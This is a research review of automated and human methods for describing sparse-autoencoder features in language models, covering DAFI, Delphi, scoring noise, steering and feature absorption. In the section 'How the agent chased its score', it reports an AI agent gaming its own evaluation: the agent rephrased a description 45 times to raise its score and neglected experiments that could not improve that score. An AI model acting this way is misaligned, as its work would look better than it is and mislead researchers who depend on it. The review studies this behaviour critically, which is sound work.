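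VocabProj needs less compute than Token Change because it skips the later layers. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. Token Change runs the model on 32 random pieces of text, first normally and then with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit and lists the tokens whose logits changed most. With either method, a language model then writes a description from the list. Only Token Change provides causal evidence, because VocabProj doesn't intervene in the model.

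Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For the output test, the target model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the researchers strengthened either the described feature or one of two random others. A judge model then picked the set of texts that best matched the description, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

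The usual descriptions, based on activating examples, did better on the input test, and the output-based ones did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For example, one feature is active in texts about business competition and promotes the word "war", and only the two facts together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

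The group also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features. The two were similar for 41 percent of the features. The output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one for 23 percent, the two complemented each other for another 23 percent, and they had no clear relation for 13 percent.

A description of a feature's effect on the output can also help to find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, using the tokens those features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62 percent of the dead features in SAEs trained on the activations passed between layers, but only 9 percent in SAEs trained on one component within a layer. The approach is less suited to features that no word expresses, such as one that tracks a token's position in the text.

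### DAFI's hypotheses and tools

Token Change doesn't revise its description after writing it. Liu and colleagues built an agent, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), that revises its descriptions of what activates a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are connected. For the cat feature, DAFI's input hypothesis would be that words for cats activate the feature, and its output hypothesis would be that the feature promotes affectionate words. The functional hypothesis, which links the two, would be that the feature pushes the model towards affectionate language when the text is about cats.

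DAFI can learn which inputs activate a feature by fetching examples from Neuronpedia or by searching for triggers itself. In the search, it places each of about 256,000 vocabulary tokens in a very short text, such as "The" followed by the token, and records the feature's activation. For one feature, Neuronpedia's 45 examples consisted mostly of the English word "the". The search found "Nel", "Nella" and "Nei", and the agent described the feature as activating on Italian words that combine "in" with "the". This description passed every activation test.

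Another feature did not activate on any token in the vocabulary when the token stood alone, so testing only single tokens would have suggested that the feature was dead. When DAFI put "Despite" in front of each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "flawless" and "reassurance".

DAFI tests a feature's effect on the output by changing the feature's strength in texts that already activate it, normally at the token where it is strongest. It records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. If the result is unclear, the agent can choose a different text, token or strength. Token Change instead uses random text, where a feature for cats, for example, would usually be inactive, so it can miss what the feature does in texts that activate it.

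After each round, DAFI scores all three hypotheses and repeats only the steps related to a failure. If texts that should activate the feature don't, it narrows the input hypothesis. If near misses activate the feature, it adds exclusions. If the output hypothesis fails, it can collect more tokens, steer in other texts or reword the hypothesis. It stops when everything passes, when it no longer makes progress, or after ten rounds, and returns the best set of three hypotheses from any round.

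In one run, DAFI's first attempt mixed words for adding with a broader group of words related to "supplement" and failed all three tests. After five rounds, DAFI had narrowed the input to words for adding in several languages, including "append" and "bolt on", and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". All three hypotheses then passed with high scores.

DAFI also keeps notes, which Liu and colleagues call skills, on successful revisions. Some cover a single case, and others cover a general pattern, such as which kind of evidence to collect after a particular failure. The agent consults them when it works on later features.

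### The Input, Output and Functional scores

The Input score combines two results. Activation coverage is the share of texts written to fit the input hypothesis that do activate the feature. Boundary rejection is the share of near misses that leave it inactive. The score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{rejection}}{\text{coverage} + \text{rejection}}$$

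If nine out of ten fitting texts activate the feature and seven out of ten near misses don't, coverage is 0.9, rejection is 0.7, and the Input score is 1.26 / 1.6, or 0.79. The hypothesis fails because DAFI requires coverage and rejection each to reach 0.8. Perfect coverage would raise the Input score to 0.82, but the hypothesis would still fail.

The Output score compares the output hypothesis with the recorded changes in logits. A judge model marks the tokens that fit the hypothesis, both among those that rose and among those that fell:

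$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{total rise of fitting tokens} - \text{total fall of fitting tokens}}{\text{total rise of all recorded tokens}}$$

In an invented example, strengthening the cat feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "Tuesday" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 3. The hypothesis "affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the total rise of 6, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The broader "adjectives for animals" also fits "fierce", so it scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33. The pass mark is 0.5, so only the first hypothesis passes. Liu and colleagues introduced the subtraction because an earlier version of the score, which counted only tokens whose logits rose, gave high scores to hypotheses broad enough to cover everything.

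A judge model sees the evidence from both ends of a proposed connection and gives the connection a Functional score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that nothing supports the connection, 3 means that it is plausible but weakly grounded, and 5 means that the evidence strongly supports it. A functional hypothesis needs a score of at least 4.

### What DAFI achieves, and at what cost

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with SAGE on the input side and with Token Change on the output side, using features from Gemma 2 2B. They also gave the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with written instructions and the same experimental pipeline. DAFI and Claude Code both ran on the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

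| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Functional score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 0.78 | – | – | 796,000 |
| Token Change | 100 | – | 0.28 | – | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, limited budget | 25 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 2.8 | 3.1 million |
| Claude Code, no limit | 25 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 13.3 million |
| DAFI | 100 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 758,000 |

DAFI outperforms SAGE mostly because it rejects near misses more often, with a boundary rejection of 0.91 compared with SAGE's 0.73. Their coverage differs by only 7 points. DAFI's lead over Token Change is larger, but a Token Change description costs less than a hundredth as much, which matters when there are a million features to describe.

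Without a token limit, Claude Code did about as well as DAFI but used over 17 times as many tokens. All three of its hypotheses passed for 19 of 25 features (76 percent), compared with 80 percent of 250 features for DAFI. When Claude Code was limited to the number of tokens DAFI uses, all three passed for 2 of 25 features. That result mostly reflects its first attempts, because it always completed its first round, which alone exceeded the limit. DAFI's first attempts passed for 8 percent of features, so the gains in both systems come from revision, and DAFI's advantage is that it uses fewer tokens to revise.

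Skills improved DAFI's results further. Liu and colleagues tested it on the same 50 features at intervals while it collected skills from 120 others. The joint pass rate, the share of features for which all three hypotheses passed, rose from 58 to 92 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from 4.0 to 2.4. Most of the gain in the pass rate came from skills collected on the first 20 features. Skills learned on Gemma helped less on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, where the average Output score rose from 0.42 to 0.49, still below the pass mark for a single feature.

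The pass rates depend heavily on the pass marks. Raising the required Functional score from 4 to 5 would reduce the share of the 250 features that pass from 80 to 16 percent. Requiring 0.9 for coverage and rejection would instead reduce it to 50 percent.

### How often the two ends differ in meaning

Both the input and output hypotheses passed for 215 of the 250 features. Liu and colleagues sorted these features by how the input and output meanings relate, using a language model and their own review.

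| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept at both ends | 29.3% | construction materials → "mortar", "limestone" |
| Shift: different concepts with a supported connection | 63.7% | tourism → "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" → "whilst", "enquiry" |

The input and output meanings differ for 70.7 percent of these features, counting both shifts and breaks, but this figure depends on how strictly one defines "the same concept". For example, one published shift is from legal citations to "Code", "amended" and "statutes", which another reader might well call equivalent. When two researchers independently labelled 40 features, they chose the same relation for only 70 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, using different features and categories, found that 59 percent of their pairs were not similar. In both studies, a description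 of what triggers a feature was often a poor guide to its effects, but the exact share is uncertain.

### Are the scores reliable?

DAFI revises its hypotheses until they score well on the same three measures that Liu and colleagues use to evaluate it, so a high final score is partly a result of this selection. Two of the three scores also depend on language models' judgments, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the hypotheses and judged them.

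To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, rescore the final hypotheses without seeing the original scores. It agreed with DeepSeek on whether a hypothesis passed in 87 percent of cases for the Output score and 80 percent for the Functional score. Two researchers also rated the functional hypotheses for 40 features without seeing the scores or each other's ratings. One researcher's pass decisions matched the Functional score for 95 percent of the features, and the other's for 92.5 percent. Both raters co-wrote the study, so they were not entirely independent, but these checks are fairly good evidence that the judge's scores are not arbitrary or biased towards its own writing.

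Agreement between judges doesn't rule out other problems. The Output score measures how well the output hypothesis summarises tokens from the same intervention that produced the hypothesis, so a good score doesn't establish that the feature promotes these tokens in new texts. On the Functional score, an agent fails if it answers that no meaningful connection exists, though this may be the right answer for a feature like the one that links "progress" to British spellings. The agent therefore has a reason to keep looking for a plausible story, and the human raters also judged plausibility.

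*AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, comes closer to an outside check. It uses a feature to push a model towards a concept while the model follows an ordinary instruction. A judge model then rates whether the concept appears, whether the model followed the instruction and whether the text is fluent. Simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Arad and colleagues attributed this partly to the choice of features. When they kept only features that strongly raised their own top tokens in a quick test, the average score in one layer of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.29 to 0.55. That is close to the 0.60 that the benchmark reports for a light form of fine-tuning, but far below the 1.08 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

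Liu and colleagues tried both selection methods on 500 concept-feature pairs in Gemma 2 2B. For DAFI's selection, a language model read DAFI's hypotheses and scores for each pair and judged whether the feature would steer well. They compared the methods by steering score, averaged over different shares of pairs kept (the area under a curve). DAFI's selection scored 23.2 percent higher than no selection and 30.5 percent higher than the method of Arad and colleagues, which therefore scored slightly lower than no selection. The two studies used different models, judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one on the larger model.

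The steering result is stronger evidence for DAFI than DAFI's own scores are, because a different model judged the texts and DAFI did not revise its hypotheses to improve those ratings. But the practical gain is small, since a 23.2 percent improvement raises the average from 0.14 without selection to about 0.17. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* also reports only a weak rank correlation, about 0.3, between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

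### The same feature at other strengths and in other texts

A feature's effect on the output can change with the steering strength, though an output hypothesis describes it as a single effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found such a change for a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. The feature's activating texts suggested the description "AI self-disclaimer", for sentences in which the model says it has no personal feelings. They asked the model about its identity and counted these disclaimers at five steering strengths, where negative values suppress the feature. For scale, the activations have an average length of about 1,600.

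| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At +500, strengthening the feature removed the disclaimers, which would not be expected if the feature simply produced them. The model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher ("I ponder on the nature of thought"). Most of these answers soon repeated themselves. Only 12 of 96 had varied wording without repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for degenerate text flagged none of the answers at +500.

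A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. Moderate suppression reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 6 to 100 percent, while the text stayed as varied as before. Features with such a clean effect may be rare, since a search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no others. But the search could easily have missed some, because strong steering garbled so much of Qwen's text.

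An agent that steers at one strength could miss such a switch, and one that doesn't check the text carefully could mistake a breakdown in the text for the feature's effect. An agent also needs a comparison with random directions, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together and found that 7 of 72 outputs contained meaningless placeholders, such as a tomato soup recipe that listed "Vc. 100+". Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 outputs, so the effect was specific to those features. Suppressing any one of the three at the same setting left the recipes intact, so an agent that tests features one at a time would have missed this effect.

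A feature's effect also varies between texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in up to 64 contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Of 239 features that are active when the model copies a word or applies a rule given in the prompt, only 3 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Removing such features can still reduce accuracy. In a task where the model had to output the label that the prompt attached to certain words, removing nine of them together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing similar random sets left it at 94 percent on average.

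This is probably because a feature that helps copy a word will promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Token Change averages the changes over many texts, which would cancel out most of this effect. A useful description would have to name the operation, such as repeating the word that followed the current one last time, rather than a set of tokens.

Features connected with facts, in this case which country a city is in, more often had effects that followed a few directions, but only 25 of about 10,600 features with enough data had a single consistent direction. The test is strict because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary, so a feature could raise the score for "France" every time and still fail if its effects on other tokens varied. Hoang and colleagues also studied only one layer of one small model, and many features fitted none of their categories.

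*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict from a feature's basic statistics, before any steering, how consistent its effect will be and how much it will disturb other features. Choosing features by these predictions made steering cleaner in new texts, although what improved differed between models.

DAFI's output hypotheses are especially vulnerable to this variation because the agent steers in at most five texts at a time and may switch to other texts or another strength when the Output score is low. A hypothesis that passes may therefore hold only for the texts and strength the agent settled on. To test this, an agent could keep the hypothesis fixed, steer the feature at several strengths in new texts, and count how often the predicted tokens are more likely than when it steers with a random direction.

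## Are the agents' descriptions better, or only better scored?

SAGE and DAFI improved most on tests that resemble the experiments they run while writing a description. Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026) instead used the standard detection and fuzzing scores to compare an agent's descriptions with Delphi's one-shot descriptions and with descriptions by human experts. The agent's descriptions scored no better than Delphi's, and the experts' descriptions scored far below both.

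### Where one-shot descriptions fail

Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They checked whether each description covered most of the feature's activity, fit into one or two short sentences, held up against attempts to disprove it, had clear boundaries, and mentioned any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 (38 percent) failed at least one of these criteria.

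| Failure | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a long list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Effect on the output not recognised | 7 | an account of the inputs for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for "temporal information in formal event announcements" and a little more |

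The seven output failures are unsurprising, because Delphi doesn't show the describing model which output tokens a feature promotes. Excluding those seven failures, 12 of the 50 descriptions failed. The 38 percent failure rate also depends on the two researchers' standards, and with a sample of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

### What the agent could do, and how it scored

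The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and had tools for each kind of failure. It could fetch examples from the whole range of activation strengths, look up the tokens a feature promotes, steer the model, score a draft description, and save notes. Its most useful tool let it test hypotheses on texts that should activate the feature, texts that shouldn't, contrasting pairs, and texts designed to disprove the hypothesis. For a feature that responds to recorded evidence, the agent wrote sentences about music videos and found that the word "video" alone did not activate the feature.

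The averages for 27 features show no overall gain from using the agent, though in some cases it corrected a clear mistake. Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times what Paulo and colleagues estimate for a one-shot description.

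| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score, which is based on closeness in meaning, barely distinguishes the three methods, and Paulo and colleagues found that it agrees poorly with people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.32). The study's summary gives 82 percent for the agent, 84 for Delphi and 58 for the experts, but the experts' figure is their detection score alone. Their average, which is comparable to the other two figures, is 67.6 percent.

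### Why the fuller descriptions scored worse

One of the 27 features responds to the phrase "so far". Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent on detection. The expert described the feature as active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description scored 59 percent, not much better than guessing.

Any text that fits the short description also fits the long one. If the scorer applied both literally, the long description could lose points only on inactive texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". Few random texts do, so most of the loss must come from how the scorer used the description. If half the test texts activate the feature and the scorer never wrongly accepts an inactive one, it recognised 95 percent of the activating texts with the short description and only 18 percent with the long one. Haiku, which also did the scoring,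 may have treated each clause as another condition the text had to meet.

Descriptions with qualifiers can also be ambiguous. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* quotes a 2023 GPT-4 description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", that leaves readers unsure whether question marks count. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's neuron explanations contain the phrase "related to", which also makes it unclear what they cover.

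The expert's description of the feature that anticipates words about applications scored low, at 55 percent, for another reason. It described this effect, which detection doesn't test. Delphi's description covered the feature's inputs and scored 85.5 percent.

The experts' descriptions were not always better, and the scorer was not always at fault. One expert description, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5 percent on detection and 26.5 percent on fuzzing. A scorer that ignored the description would get about 50 percent, so the description led the scorer to choose the wrong texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the description accurate when they tested it by hand, but a description that misleads its reader this badly is hard to call good.

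They also point out that a feature's strongest examples often share a clear pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98 percent of its activations, look much noisier. This is probably because a strong activation requires a close match with the feature's encoder weights, but a weak one can come from a partial match with a related concept. An expert who tries to cover the weak activations has to add exceptions, which make the description harder to apply. Paulo and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but their accuracy dropped faster on weakly activating ones.

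In the same study by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions written by a person scored about as well as those by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the experts in the SPAR study probably scored badly because of the kind of description they were aiming for, not because people are generally worse at the task.

A generative test like that of He and colleagues would settle whether the expert's longer "so far" description is right. A language model given that description should write sentences with "thus far" and "to date". If these sentences activate the feature, Delphi's description is too narrow despite its score of 97.5 percent.

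### How the agent chased its score

Because the agent could score its own drafts, it began to optimize for the score. On the feature about nonstandard grammar, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2 percent, without running another experiment. Parkhamchuk and Payne had built a steering tool for the output features that one-shot descriptions miss, but the agent rarely used it because nothing it learned from steering could raise a detection or fuzzing score. As the researchers revised its instructions, the agent's descriptions grew more like Delphi's.

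They cite the 0.81 correlation between the agent's scores and Delphi's as a sign of this convergence. That is weak evidence, because some features are easier to describe than others, so two quite different sets of descriptions would also tend to score well on the same features.

In several runs, the agent also reached a correct description partway through, kept refining it, and finished with a worse one. Its runs used between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens, and it tended to rely on its latest results and neglect earlier ones. It consistently did better when it had to save its observations and reread them before writing the final description. DAFI reduces this problem more simply by returning the best hypotheses from any round.

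A short script tried several ways of describing a feature and kept the highest-scoring result. It outscored both Delphi and the agent. Taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even when the descriptions are equally good, so the script's higher score may not be evidence that its descriptions were better.

### How noisy are detection and fuzzing?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this noise on two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They scored the same features repeatedly, each time changing one part of the procedure, and calculated the intraclass correlation:

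$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's score across the repetitions. The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every repetition, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

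| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the texts | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |

Fuzzing scores changed a great deal when only the wording of a description changed. An agent that rephrases a description 45 times and keeps the best version can therefore raise the fuzzing score without learning anything about the feature. Detection scores are robust to wording but depend heavily on which examples the test includes. The ten highest-scoring features on one random draw of examples overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict.

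Averages over many features are much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. So the SPAR study's finding that the agent and Delphi score about the same is more trustworthy than the count of which method won on which feature. A low ICC can also mean that the features differ little from one another, so the table may exaggerate the noise. The table is still hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings, though the two studies used different target models and scorers.

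Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way pipelines build fuzzing tests also lets a simple rule score well without reading the description. Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 small mostly cut each activating text so that the feature's strongest token is in the middle. That token is almost always highlighted, whereas the middle token of an inactive text almost never is. On 500 features, a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is highlighted reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the description. Chen had to reconstruct the highlights from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counts highlighted tokens, and so depends less on this reconstruction, reached 0.969. Current Delphi code no longer centres the texts by default, but it always highlights the same position in inactive texts, and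 a rule based on that position reached 0.978.

The language models don't seem to have exploited the middle token. When it pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose that answer, but there were only 16 such cases for each model. A separate test of simulation scores on 49 features did not show that centring changes which features rank highest.

Chen found another flaw that could affect the SPAR comparison directly. In the version of Delphi that Chen examined, the describing model had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature. If Parkhamchuk and Payne used a version with this flaw, Delphi's descriptions had a small unfair advantage over the experts'.

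These problems have fairly simple remedies. Chen recommends cutting texts at random positions, choosing highlights in the same way for active and inactive texts, and reporting the best score that a rule can get without the description. Another check is to swap descriptions between features. On randomly cut texts, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it had the right descriptions and 0.013 when it had the wrong ones, so it was clearly using them. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws and reporting how closely the results agree.

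### Do descriptions predict activity on new text?

Even a noiseless score can miss errors if the test texts come from a corpus. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* illustrates this with a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that says "2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the five random texts will include it in only about one test in 200, and in the other 199 the explanation will get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

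The researchers therefore wrote new sentences based on the explanations to test them. For 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, they had GPT-3.5 list words that fit each explanation. Only 64 percent of the fitting words activated the neuron (precision), and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the words that did activate it (recall). Among these 300, explanations with higher simulation scores did no better on the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

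They also tested whether the neurons affected the output as the explanations suggested. For neurons supposedly about places, they used prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", replaced the neurons' values with those from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model then named that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had no more effect than randomly chosen ones.

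*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* showed that an SAE feature can also stay inactive on a new text because the feature itself is unreliable. Its test, which uses no descriptions, measures a feature's sensitivity as the share of ten new texts that activate it. The new texts are modelled on 15 examples that activate the feature. To check that they were similar to the originals, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with the original examples. They judged 79 percent indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for texts that did activate the feature.

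This work's figures don't support Parkhamchuk and Payne's claim that it found poor sensitivity in most interpretable features. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in an SAE with a million features, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The true share may be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that depend on long contexts, which together made up 79 percent of the features in SAEs of this size. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

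### A weak agent, or a ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest two reasons why their agent only equalled Delphi. The agent may have been too weak, or both methods may already be close to the highest score these features allow. They take the experts' low scores as weak evidence for the second reason, since even people with every tool could not do better. But the experts weren't trying to maximise the score, so we can't infer much from their results about how high a description could score. The results do show that descriptions can score lower because of the qualities the experts were aiming for.

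The scores for different kinds of features are better evidence. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped the 27 features by the share of each feature's activations that falls on its most common token.

| Share on the most common token | Features | Best of the three | Experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.2–0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
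| 0.1–0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

The best score falls by 15 points as features become more diffuse, which fits the idea that some features have no short, accurate description. But three of the groups contain only five features, and the best of three descriptions isn't necessarily the best possible. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that all three methods converge near the ceiling on difficult features, but the experts are still 17 points below the best score in the most diffuse group.

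There are also good reasons to think the agent was weak. It abandoned experiments for rephrasing and lost track of its findings, which a larger model might do less. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) had ten newer agents search an SAE for the feature that best represents a given concept. The agents' overall scores ranged from 50 to 66, compared with 86 for features chosen by experts, and their ranking closely followed a general index of model capability (rank correlation 0.80). Finding a feature differs from describing one, but both depend on designing tests and reading the results correctly. InterpAgent's revisions were also worst with its smallest model.

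The SPAR study tested 27 features from one layer and used Haiku both to write the descriptions and to score them. Its agent did not improve on one-shot descriptions as measured by detection and fuzzing, but its descriptions may have been better in ways those scores miss, and a stronger agent might do better. Measuring how much the features themselves limit the scores requires a test that doesn't depend on descriptions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing tests for this purpose and compares the results with human judgments. If a feature also does badly on such a test, a better description probably won't help much.

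## What can a sparse autoencoder miss, merge or split?

Some features may have no short, accurate description, no matter how capable the agent is. But even an agent with a perfect description of every feature could draw wrong conclusions about the target model, because an SAE's features don't match the model's concepts one to one. A concept may have no feature, be split across several, or share one with other concepts.

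### Activity outside the features

The reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features leave out, comes partly from missing concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 small. The SAE with 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 features has nothing similar. When the "make sure" feature was active, the error was 22 percent higher than at other times for the smaller SAE and 13 percent higher for the larger one. The smaller SAE therefore seems to lose information about the phrase. The larger SAE had 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller one, and the errors followed the same pattern on average.

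Training a larger SAE helps only up to a point. Increasing the number of features 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304, removed 58 percent of the error.

Reconstruction error makes it hard to interpret an ablation that doesn't change the model's behaviour. Researchers often add the error back when they ablate a feature, so that the model otherwise runs normally. Any information in the error still reaches the later layers. If an agent ablates every gender feature it can find and the model still ranks women lower, gender could be the cause anyway, because the error may carry information about it.

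### One concept, several features

Splitting happens when a concept with one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma 2 2B had two features for words that start with L, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. Both are easy to understand, and some investigations need the finer distinction.

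Splitting misleads an agent that stops at the first matching feature. Suppose one feature responds to women's first names and another to "she" and "her". Ablating only the first might barely change how the model ranks job applications, and the agent would wrongly conclude that gender has little effect on the ranking.

An agent with labelled examples can test for splitting. Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score falls as false alarms or misses increase.

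### General features that stay silent

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stays inactive on some examples of its concept, where a more specific feature represents the concept instead. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that appears to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can name that word's first letter. A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead.

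The direction of the "short" feature includes a small component for "starts with S". Ablating the feature made the model much less likely to choose S as the first letter. When the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. So the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information.

The sparsity penalty explains why SAEs learn this arrangement. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ its direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activations are $\mathbf{p}$ on other S-words and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ on "short". If the SAE has one feature for each direction, both are active on "short" with strength 1, and the penalty is

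$$\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda.$$

The SAE can instead give the "short" feature the direction $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, and keep the S feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to

$$\lambda\,\|\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda.$$

To stay off on "short", the S feature only needs the encoder weights $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{c}$, which give 1 on other S-words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The same incentive exists whenever a specific concept always comes with a general one.

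Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly replaces it. They tested only features for the first letter of a word, so we don't know how common absorption is for other concepts, such as gender.

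An agent that relies on a general feature can wrongly conclude that the model failed to represent something. If a feature for women's names is inactive on "Danielle", the model may still represent that Danielle is probably a woman through a feature for that particular name.

### Several concepts, one feature

The sparsity penalty also favours merging concepts that occur together. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features needs two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine can have one for every combination, so that only one is active at a time. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no feature for blue.

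To look for such combinations in a real model, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that represent scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model saw only descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the description of the whole feature from five options. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts are therefore informative, though the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

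Polysemantic features, such as the one SAGE described for both "amnesty" and "Armstrong", are different because each meaning activates them on its own.

A feature that mixes two concepts can lead an agent to blame the wrong one. Suppose strengthening a feature for nurses lowers the model's rating of an applicant. If the feature's direction also includes a component for women, the agent can't tell from this experiment whether the model reacted to the profession or the gender.

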